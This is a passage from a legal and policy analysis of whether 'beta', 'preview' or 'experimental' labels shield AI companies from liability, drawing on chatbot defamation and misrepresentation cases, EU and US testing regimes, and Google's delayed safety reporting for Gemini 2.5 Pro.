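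The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether a warning would have protected the company.

Starbuck's second lawsuit, filed against Google in Delaware in October 2025, has gone further. It concerns 22 statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on such answers because it warns users about accuracy. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

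Adams did not decide whether Google's warnings were good enough. She had no evidence of their wording, their prominence or which users had seen them, and she declined to assume that the people who read about Starbuck had also read a warning. She noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief would therefore not have been enough to defeat a claim under Delaware law, although Google can still argue that a reasonable reader would not have taken the statements as fact.

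Two of Starbuck's allegations could make the warnings less relevant. He says Google deliberately built its AI to defame people like him, and Google cited no case in which a disclaimer excused an intentional falsehood. He also says he had already complained to Google. Its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does little to excuse a company for repeating a specific mistake it knows about.

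That second allegation matters here because every error users report during a preview makes it harder for the company to argue later that nobody there knew, even if the report concerned an earlier version. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, when the chatbot was still called Bard, which Google had launched as "an early experiment". Adams was willing to consider the complaints about Bard because Google had combined Bard with its successor, Gemini.

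Starbuck is still far from winning. His evidence of deliberate bias is chatbot output describing such bias, and the chatbot is also his source for the claim that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods about him. The lawsuit shouldn't rest on the chatbot's description of its own design, because the chatbot invents things. Adams accepted these allegations only because, at this stage, she had to ask whether they were possible, not whether they were likely. Starbuck also mentions two people who asked him about the claims in person, but his lawyer conceded that Starbuck may struggle to identify them.

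Walters v. OpenAI also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024. OpenAI won 16 months later, once it had evidence of what Riehl had seen and thought. A company may therefore win a defamation case because of a warning, but probably not early or cheaply.

### German courts and AI answers

German courts have been less receptive to the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money. Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), banned xAI from repeating the claim. It found that readers would not discount a post merely because an AI had written it, particularly since Grok's posts described its answers as based on facts.

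Munich's regional court dealt with the argument in more detail in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that when someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The suggested search produced an AI Overview, Google's automatic summary of search results, which began with "Yes" and described dishonest subscriptions and bills for phone calls that were never made. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

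Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I (2026) replied that a publisher is generally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. The overview was a complete answer, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

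That last point applies to most AI products. Companies sell them as a way to save time, but checking every answer uses up the time saved.

Google had labelled the text as an AI overview and put further information behind a small menu. A prominent warning inside the overview would have answered the objection that nothing suggested the text was unreliable, but it might not have dealt with the rule about further research. Evidence that Google had taken care would not have helped much either, because a German court can ban a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The publishers got an injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no compensation. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor's report for Deutsche Welle.

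Other German rulings have gone better for Google. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that the company could in principle be liable for a false overview, but found that the medical summary at issue was not false when read in full. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's complaint about overviews that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations, reasoning that users see such texts as information drawn from other websites. The law firm Grünecker considers the Berlin view closer to how AI search works in practice (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

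The two decisions can be reconciled fairly easily because their facts differed. Berlin was a trademark case, and according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the overviews there largely matched the search results and linked each statement to one of them. In Munich, the AI had made up the connection between the publishers and the dishonest companies, so no other website was responsible for it.

### Chatbots that answer for an organisation

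A warning is even less help to an organisation that uses a chatbot to answer questions about itself. People have much less reason to doubt information about fares on an airline's own website than a general chatbot's claims about a stranger.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy his ticket immediately and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

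The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

No preview label was at issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but the claim required reasonable reliance on what the chatbot said, which a label could have affected. "Beta" next to the chatbot's name would probably have made little difference, but a notice reading "This assistant may get refund rules wrong, so check our fares page before you book" might have defeated the claim. Few airlines would want to display that notice, since it would make customers doubt that the assistant was useful.

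An appeal court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had falsely told a visitor that the company's two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that it did not control individual answers and that the public knows AI is prone to error. The court ruled against it. Aesthetify had stopped the false answers by changing the chatbot's instructions and adding a filter, and the judges took this as proof that it had enough control to be responsible. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the decision as consistent with the Canadian one. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the German decision was not yet final in June, and Aesthetify could appeal to the country's highest civil court.

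### New York City's pilot

New York City launched a pilot chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, found that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. The page carried a warning that the chatbot might sometimes produce incorrect or harmful content. But the chatbot said yes when a reporter asked whether its answers could serve as professional business advice.

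Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that this is how new technology improves. The city strengthened the warning and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down.

The word "pilot" described the city's plans accurately, but a waiter whose employer had asked the chatbot about tips would never have seen it. He could still claim his money from the employer, because wrong advice from a city website generally does not change what the law requires. The employer would be worse off than Moffatt, since New York courts rarely hold a city to incorrect information from its staff and are probably no more likely to hold it to a chatbot's. The business would bear most of the legal risk with or without the label, which is a good reason for a city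 not to offer advice it hasn't tested.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple defended its software's false statements by pointing to a beta label. In December 2024 Apple Intelligence, which shortened notifications on iPhones, summarised a group of BBC News alerts as reporting that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. The following month another summary of BBC alerts named the winner of the world darts championship before the final had taken place.

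The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple replied that its Apple Intelligence features were in beta and that it was improving them with users' feedback. It promised an update that would make it clearer when a text was a summary by Apple's software. The BBC and other critics considered this inadequate, and about ten days later Apple suspended summaries for news apps.

Apple's answer did not account for the BBC, whose name appeared on the false report even though it had not agreed to take part in a test. An iPhone owner who had switched on the feature might have known that it was a beta, but even the owner had little reason to doubt a notification that looked like news from the BBC.

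When Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025, it made them optional and warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning. Unlike the label "beta", this warning describes the possible error. Readers can check a summary by opening the article, but they have to do so before they repeat the news.

### When a label is enough

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot in research preview about a woman who has applied for a flat. The chatbot invents an eviction, and he turns her down. The preview label probably won't defeat her claim against the AI company. The label gave no warning that the chatbot invents court records, the landlord believed the answer, and she lost the flat as a result. In an American court, she would still have to prove that the company was at fault, and the company could contest that with evidence of careful testing.

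The company's position would be much stronger if a notice beside the answer had said that the model may invent court records and had linked to the official register. A reasonable landlord would then have checked, and one who didn't would bear more of the blame. The company might win on the same ground as OpenAI did against Walters, though its case would be weaker than OpenAI's because the landlord believed the accusation.

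The protection would shrink again once she reported the error. If the chatbot repeated the invented eviction to the next landlord, the company could no longer argue that it had no reason to suspect that particular statement. If a letting agency put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its flats, an applicant who relied on a wrong answer about the deposit could sue the agency, much as Moffatt sued Air Canada.

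## Laws that give testing and unfinished products a special status

In most lawsuits over a preview, the outcome depends partly on what the label told people. Some regulatory laws instead treat a product differently because it is unfinished or being tested, regardless of what users understood about it. Companies must meet conditions to get this treatment, and an AI preview that anyone can join would usually fail at least one of them.

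### Beta software in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, comes closest to a legal rule about the word "beta". Under Article 4(3), EU countries may not block unfinished software that falls short of those requirements if the company offers it only for as long as testing requires. The company must also state visibly that the software does not comply with the Act and will be available only for testing.

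The word "beta" would not be enough, because it mentions neither the law nor the restriction to testing. A sufficient sign might read "This version does not meet EU cybersecurity requirements and is for testing only." Few companies would want to put that sign on a product they hoped people would use at work.

The European Union lists alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates in the recitals as examples of unfinished software. It adds that companies should assess the risks before releasing such software, meet the security requirements as far as possible and never force users to upgrade to a test version. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own, so a company that skipped the risk assessment might still argue that it had met the conditions in Article 4(3). Article 4(3) does not apply to safety components, which protect people from a dangerous failure.

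Whether the Act covers an AI preview depends on how people get it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, explains that the Act covers apps people download but not web applications they only access. If a downloaded app can't work without its maker's servers, the Act also covers the processing on those servers. The Act would not have covered ChatGPT's original preview, which ran in a browser, but it could cover a phone app connected to the same model.

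Google's Antigravity is also a program that people install. Its preview had no end date, and the Greek photographer who lost his files was using it to build an app, not to test it for Google. If a tool like that didn't meet the security requirements, the beta rule would probably not protect it.

Companies don't need the exemption yet. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, but most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The exemption only prevents authorities from blocking a release, so someone the software injures could still sue under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

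### Testing on real people under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company therefore can't avoid the Act by opening a model to the public and calling that a test.

Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems on real people before the systems go on sale. These include many of the systems that employers use to choose staff and banks use to assess borrowers. A company that wants to try a hiring tool on 200 job applicants, for example, must first write a test plan and submit it to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond. In some countries, no response counts as approval. The company must usually also register the test in an EU database.

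The applicants must then give informed consent. The company has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, how to withdraw and how to ask for the tool's decision to be reversed or ignored. Police tests do not need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved. Qualified staff must supervise every test. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. The company must report any serious incident and fix the problem. If it does not fix the problem, it must suspend or end the test.

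These conditions are very close to van de Poel's. Article 60 also requires job applicants themselves to agree to the testing of a hiring tool. With a preview label, the employer accepts the terms when it signs up, and the applicants may never learn that the tool exists.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It also added Article 60a, under which member states may allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. National schemes for these tests must include most of Article 60's conditions, including informed consent and the time limit, but they can omit the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This exception is realistic because a car's turn into oncoming traffic can't be reversed, but it removes a safeguard from tests in which a mistake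 could kill someone.

Under Article 60, a company remains liable for any damage its test causes. The amendments left that rule alone.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a system for a limited time before release, under a public authority's supervision and following a plan they have agreed on. Every EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The Commission's AI Office may also set one up for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. A company such as OpenAI could in principle apply to test a chatbot there, although small and medium-sized companies would get priority.

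Authorities can't fine a company for breaking the AI Act during a sandbox trial if it follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Fines for most violations can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But ordinary liability rules still require the company to compensate any third party the experiment harms.

This division is sensible. It would look odd for a company to be fined over a failed test that the regulator itself had approved and monitored, but an injured person didn't approve the test and should still be able to seek compensation.

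### Does a public preview reach the market?

Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a product on the market, the EU's term for first supplying it commercially. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that for a general-purpose model, this happens when the model first becomes available in the EU, including through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), a download, a cloud service or an application. The law firm Freshfields notes that this applies whether or not the company charges.

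A chatbot preview that anyone in the EU can open therefore almost certainly counts. The company's duties begin with the preview rather than at general availability. For a general-purpose model, they include technical documentation, a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

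The argument that a free research preview is not a commercial activity might work for a university laboratory that shares a model with a few colleagues. It is much less convincing for a company that hopes to sell the product, as OpenAI soon did with ChatGPT. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines supplying a product in nearly the same way, treats an intention to make money from software as a sign of commercial activity.

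The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a company that ignored the guidance would take a considerable risk.

A company can avoid the question by keeping the preview out of Europe, as OpenAI did at first with Operator. This protects Europeans by denying them access but leaves American users without added protection.

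### "Deploy" in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and both laws define "deploy". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use, copy or modify it, or build it into other software. Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count.

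The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains a practically identical definition. The bill rewrote the state's RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

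The exception only lets a company delay its transparency report while it is letting outsiders use a new model solely to evaluate it. The company must publish the report by the time it deploys the model, and the report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

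The other main duties also apply during testing. In California a company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and in New York within 72 hours. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In New York, large developers must also file a statement about who they are and who owns them before they can develop a frontier model there.

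Neither law mentions betas or previews. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" before publishing a safety report. A company that did the same with a model covered by SB 53 would probably break the law, because people could use the model whatever the company called it. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also treat a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Operator's unwanted eggs and the photographer's erased drive fall far below those harm thresholds.

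The laws also regulate models, but many previews are new products built on old models. A company that has already released a model and published its report can build a preview agent on it without writing another report, unless it has substantially modified the model. The agent might still be more dangerous than the original release, since it can delete files and spend money.

An injured person gains little from either definition. New York's law gives individuals no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights unchanged. It also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A company could still blame a user who ignored a preview label, and a jury would have to decide whether that was fair.

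### Testers, waiting lists and open previews

Three ways of opening a preview show how these definitions work.

A company might pay 20 security researchers to attack its model for three weeks, under a contract that forbids any other use. This is clearly evaluation, so the company has not deployed the model under California or New York law. It has probably not placed the model on the EU market either, because the researchers are not receiving a product to use. The answer could change if the company invited 20 businesses to use the model for their own work. They might send useful feedback, but whether the model counts as deployed under the American laws depends on the *primary* purpose of the access.

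Neither state specifies whose purpose counts. A company that runs a waiting list can argue that it wants to evaluate the model, while nearly everybody on the list wants help with an essay or some code. The company's purpose can't be enough by itself, because AI companies learn from all their users and could claim the exception for any release by calling it an evaluation. A court would more likely look at what the company asked people to do, how many it let in and whether they paid.

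By that standard, Microsoft's large waiting list for Bing would not have helped it, because people used the chatbot as they liked. Anthropic would have had a better argument with Claude for Chrome, since that trial was small and was meant to answer a specific question, although the participants were paying subscribers who used the tool in their own browsers. For a new model released on the same terms, publishing the report would be the safe choice. A waiting list would make even less difference in the EU, where supplying a product to only some customers can still count as placing it on the market.

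A preview open to everyone is the easiest case. Even when the company asks for feedback, it has deployed the model in both states, and it has also placed the model on the EU market if Europeans can use it.

### Investigational drugs

American law lets drug companies test unfinished products on people only in stages, whereas ChatGPT's preview had no such stages. A company normally has to send its plans and laboratory results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to anyone. The earliest trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and later ones may include several thousand if the results justify it.

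An investigational drug must carry a label that limits it to investigational use. Its maker may not advertise it as safe or effective for the condition under study. An independent board reviews the trial, and the FDA can stop it. The maker must report serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused, generally within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.

Participants in a drug trial must give informed consent, and FDA rules forbid any wording that appears to give up their right to sue for negligence. Experimental status increases what the company owes participants and leaves their legal claims intact, which is almost the opposite of an AI company's beta terms.

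The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 is the exception. It lets some patients take an investigational drug outside a trial without the FDA's approval. The patient must have a life-threatening condition, have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this, and the patient must consent in writing. The drug must have completed the first phase of testing and still be in active development.

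If everyone follows these rules, the patient can't sue the manufacturer over the drug. Doctors and others who prescribe or supply it are also protected, unless they act with gross negligence or worse. The manufacturer's protection has no such exception, so it seems to be broader. The manufacturer also can't be sued for refusing to provide the drug. It has to send the FDA a yearly summary that includes the number of patients and any known serious side effects, and it may charge only its direct costs.

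Supporters argued that companies refused dying patients' requests partly because they feared lawsuits. Critics replied that the FDA already approved about 99% of requests under its older programme for such patients, so the new law mainly removed a layer of review. The FDA's approval rate supports the critics, but the older programme did not offer manufacturers this immunity.

An AI company would have a much weaker case for similar protection for its previews. Patients who qualify for Right to Try may die before anyone finishes testing the drug, whereas most people can wait for a finished chatbot. The drug also mainly endangers the person who agreed to take it, while an AI agent can delete the records of people who never consented to its use, or make false statements about them.

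### Experimental aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration issues experimental certificates to aircraft for purposes including research, air racing and flying home-built planes. The operator must display the word "experimental" near each entrance to the cabin or cockpit, in letters at least two inches high, and must tell passengers that the aircraft is experimental before carrying them.

The FAA restricts how experimental aircraft are flown rather than relying on that label to keep people safe. It generally confines a new experimental aircraft to an assigned test area until the operator has shown that it is controllable and has no dangerous flying characteristics. For a home-built plane, this has traditionally taken 25 to 40 hours of flying, with no passengers. Operators generally need the FAA's permission to fly over densely populated areas, and they usually can't carry passengers or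 cargo for money.

People who live under an experimental plane's flight path never see the "experimental" label on its cabin door, but restrictions on where it can fly still protect them. AI companies can similarly limit where an agent operates, as Anthropic did by blocking Claude for Chrome from financial sites. Unlike a plane, which is in only one place at a time, a chatbot can talk to a million people at once, which seems a reason to limit its early release more tightly.

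Experimental certificates for research expire unless the FAA renews them, but those for home-built planes usually last indefinitely. An experimental certificate permits flight, but ordinary liability law still applies after a crash, so the builder or the maker of a faulty part can be sued.

The drug and aviation rules both restrict making money from the test. AI companies have charged for previews and advertised them freely. If a rule let them recover only their costs until general availability, they would have a strong reason to finish testing, but they might also be less willing to release early versions to small groups.

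### The Full Self-Driving Beta recall

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta had no special status in American vehicle safety law, despite the word "beta" in its name. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that had the software or were due to receive it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found that the cars could go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit.

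Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. It reported 18 warranty claims that might be related to the problem and said it knew of no deaths or injuries. Tesla fixed the software over the internet at no charge. Elon Musk objected that calling such an update a "recall" was "just flat wrong". The legal process still made Tesla describe the danger publicly and commit to a remedy.

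A recall depends on whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety, including the safety of pedestrians who don't know about the beta, so NHTSA did not treat Tesla's emailed warning to its early testers as decisive.

The agency had already challenged Tesla in October 2021 over agreements that restricted what beta drivers could share about the software. Regulators rely partly on drivers' complaints to find defects, so a company that keeps its testers quiet can hide dangers from the people who might order a fix. In a well-run trial, the company should report failures.

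At the time, California's special rules for testing self-driving cars required companies to have a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or similar cover. Companies also had to report collisions within ten days and publish how often a driver took over. Tesla told the state that its beta was only a driver-assistance feature, so these rules did not apply. It used customers as test drivers without accepting the duties of an official test.

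The argument was legally plausible, because the system needed a supervising driver. But it shows that companies may avoid a special testing status when its requirements are stricter than those for an ordinary sale. Companies could avoid AI sandboxes in the same way if they can launch a preview and accept the small chance of a fine.

### What each regime demands

The table includes both ordinary drug trials and Right to Try because they treat liability so differently. "No change" means that the status itself doesn't remove or limit an injured person's claim.

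| Regime | Who may be exposed | Consent | Time limit | Reporting | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: unfinished software | Anyone, for testing only | Visible sign, but no formal consent | As long as testing requires | None specific to the beta rule | No change |
| AI Act: real-world tests of high-risk systems | Participants in a planned test | Informed consent, with an exception for some police tests | Six months, plus up to six more | Serious incidents and final results | Company remains liable |
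| AI Act: sandboxes | Depends on the agreed plan | Depends on the agreed plan | Limited period in the plan | To the supervising authority | Company remains liable for damage, but avoids AI Act fines if it follows the plan |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: development and evaluation | Third parties whose access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | None specified | None specified | Critical incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), or 24 hours if life is in danger | No change |
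| US drug trials | Enrolled participants | Informed consent, without waiving negligence claims | Set by the trial plan | Serious unexpected reactions, usually within 7 or 15 days | No change |
| Right to Try | Patients with a life-threatening condition and no approved treatment or trial available | Written informed consent | No fixed limit | Yearly summary to the FDA | Maker protected; doctors protected except for gross negligence or worse |
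| US experimental aircraft | Crew and, after initial testing, informed passengers; limits on flying over crowded areas | Operator must inform passengers | Depends on the certificate's purpose | Accidents to federal investigators | No change |
| Full Self-Driving Beta: no special status | Drivers, passengers and everyone nearby | Drivers only | None | Safety defects, and certain crashes | No change |

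## Safety checks inside AI companies before a preview

Laws on testing mostly let AI companies decide how safe a model must be before release. If staff accept weaker evidence for a preview than for a finished product, the preview label increases the risk to users and bystanders before anyone reads it. The leading companies' written rules give little support for this. In 2025, however, Google cited an "experimental" label to explain why it had released its most powerful model without a safety report.

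### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called the "experimental" model the company's most intelligent in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". He invited feedback but did not mention safety tests. Google first offered the model to paying subscribers and on a site for developers, then opened it within days to everyone who used its Gemini app (*The latest AI news we announced in March*).

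Companies usually publish a system card with a model this powerful, but Google had not. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. According to TIME's later account, she said Google releases experimental models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a card with the production version. She added that Google had already run safety tests. But the release was hardly limited by then. Google had just offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

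Google had also made promises that did not fit this explanation. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, trace them to July 2023, when Google agreed at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders had played in the assessment. Neither promise exempted experimental models, though neither set a deadline for the report.

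On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). By then it was calling essentially the same model a "preview". Google reported in the card that the model broke its content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and said the main safety limitations were that it refused too many requests and sometimes sounded "preachy". Google listed tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, among its completed checks, but gave no results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he suggested in a thread on X that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the full release.

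Google added the missing results on 28 April, in a 17-page version. A longer technical report on the whole model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June, when the model became generally available. The campaign group PauseAI objects in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google did not name the outside testers in any of these documents, or state whether governments had been involved. Google eventually told TIME that it had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, until after the public release.

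On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians protested to the head of Google DeepMind that the word "experimental" "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations", and that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed (PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timetable for its safety reports and name its outside testers. When a member of parliament had asked about Google's compliance in July, a minister replied that the government expected companies to keep their promises, but did not say whether Google had done so for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Parallel Parliament's *Google*, 2025).

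Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. That was true, but the company didn't say when the institute had checked the model. An outside test done after a release can still find problems, but too late to inform the decision to release.

### A late report or missing tests?

One signatory, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison would be fair if Google had released the model untested, but Google denied this. It told Fortune on 2 April that it had completed internal evaluations before the release, and it repeated this in the first model card. Nothing in the public record contradicts Google's account of its ordinary tests, such as checking whether the model produces hate speech.

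The timing of the tests for dangerous abilities is less clear. In the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google removed the statement that its evaluations had taken place "prior to release" and moved the dangerous-ability tests to a separate section without dates. There it wrote that its results for Gemini 2.0 made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google would have had less need to rely on the Gemini 2.0 results if it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 before the launch. This only hints that the tests were unfinished at launch, and both of Bankston's explanations remain possible.

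Google's method allows it to release a model before running these tests. For each danger, Google sets an alert threshold well below the level at which a model could cause severe harm. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the dangerous level.

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points on some scale, the alert threshold is 70, and Google expects models to gain at most 30 points between rounds. If the current model scores 65, the next should score no more than 95. If it scores 75, the next could reach 105, so Google has to test sooner.

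This reasoning fails if a model improves faster than expected, so Google also runs the tests after an exceptional jump in capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably such a jump, at least by Google's account at launch. The label "experimental" makes no difference here, because it doesn't indicate how quickly the model improved.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a dangerous level when Google tested it, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. It solved four of the 12 hard problems in Google's new cybersecurity test. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. When Google released a new version in May, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests but relied on the March version's results for the other dangers.

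A late report is less serious than a missing test, but it still matters because outside researchers could not check Google's judgement for nearly five weeks, while a very large number of people used the model. Google could fairly reply that experimental models change quickly and that a full report on each version would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to publish a short report that the company updates, as Google eventually did, but a weak reason to publish nothing, particularly if the tests were complete.

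Google attributed its handling of safety reports to the preview label, but other companies have published reports late or not at all for products that were not previews. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles information from the web, 22 days after the tool's release in February 2025. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025, it published its assessment of the model's dangerous abilities at the same time, which shows that a preview can come with a report. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also had early access to the model this time.

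### What triggers a check

The largest AI companies have voluntary safety frameworks, which set out when the companies will test a model for catastrophic risks and what they will do if it fails. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025. In nearly all of them, a model's capability can trigger testing, and external release usually can too.

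| Company and version | What triggers a check or restriction | Exception for previews or limited releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, including every frontier model planned for external release | None, but limited access can count as a safeguard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public deployment, with reports every three to six months; some risky internal uses | None stated, but the position of restricted previews is unclear |
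| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular test rounds and exceptional jumps in capability; an extra review before general availability if a model reaches a dangerous level | None by name, but the extra review applied only to general availability |
| Meta, February 2025 | A frontier model's ability to help cause a catastrophe | None; a high-risk model stays with a core research team |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High scores on general benchmarks, followed by deeper tests | None; early release to trusted users can be a safeguard |
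| xAI, August 2025 | Results on tests of dangerous knowledge and honesty | None; xAI may limit full access to trusted users |

OpenAI's safety framework has the clearest rule. A preview of a new frontier model is an external release, so OpenAI has to test it before anyone outside can use it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, receives the results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The framework also covers significant new features and agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI could therefore have to reassess a preview agent built on an old model, even where California and New York would not require a new report. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

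Anthropic reports on its models at regular intervals rather than at each launch. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The rules on scope do not specify whether a preview for selected customers counts as public deployment. Anthropic's reports must also cover models it uses only internally if they pose certain new risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, but risks from biological weapons don't trigger this requirement. Anthropic might therefore not have to report on a restricted preview, although it could still choose to.

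Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came closest to an exception for previews. If a model reached a dangerous level, a governance body had to approve the case for its safety before "general availability". Read literally, this would have let Google offer the model to the public as an experiment before the review. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a dangerous level, so the requirement did not apply to it. When Google revised the framework that September, it said these reviews take place before external launches, which naturally includes previews.

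Several companies treat limited access as a safeguard. OpenAI, for example, can argue that a release is safe enough because the people who receive the model will not misuse it. A company may then reasonably give 50 hospitals a model that it could not safely offer to everyone. The standard is lower because the risk is smaller, but this depends on the company checking who gets access, which it doesn't do by putting a preview label on a public website.

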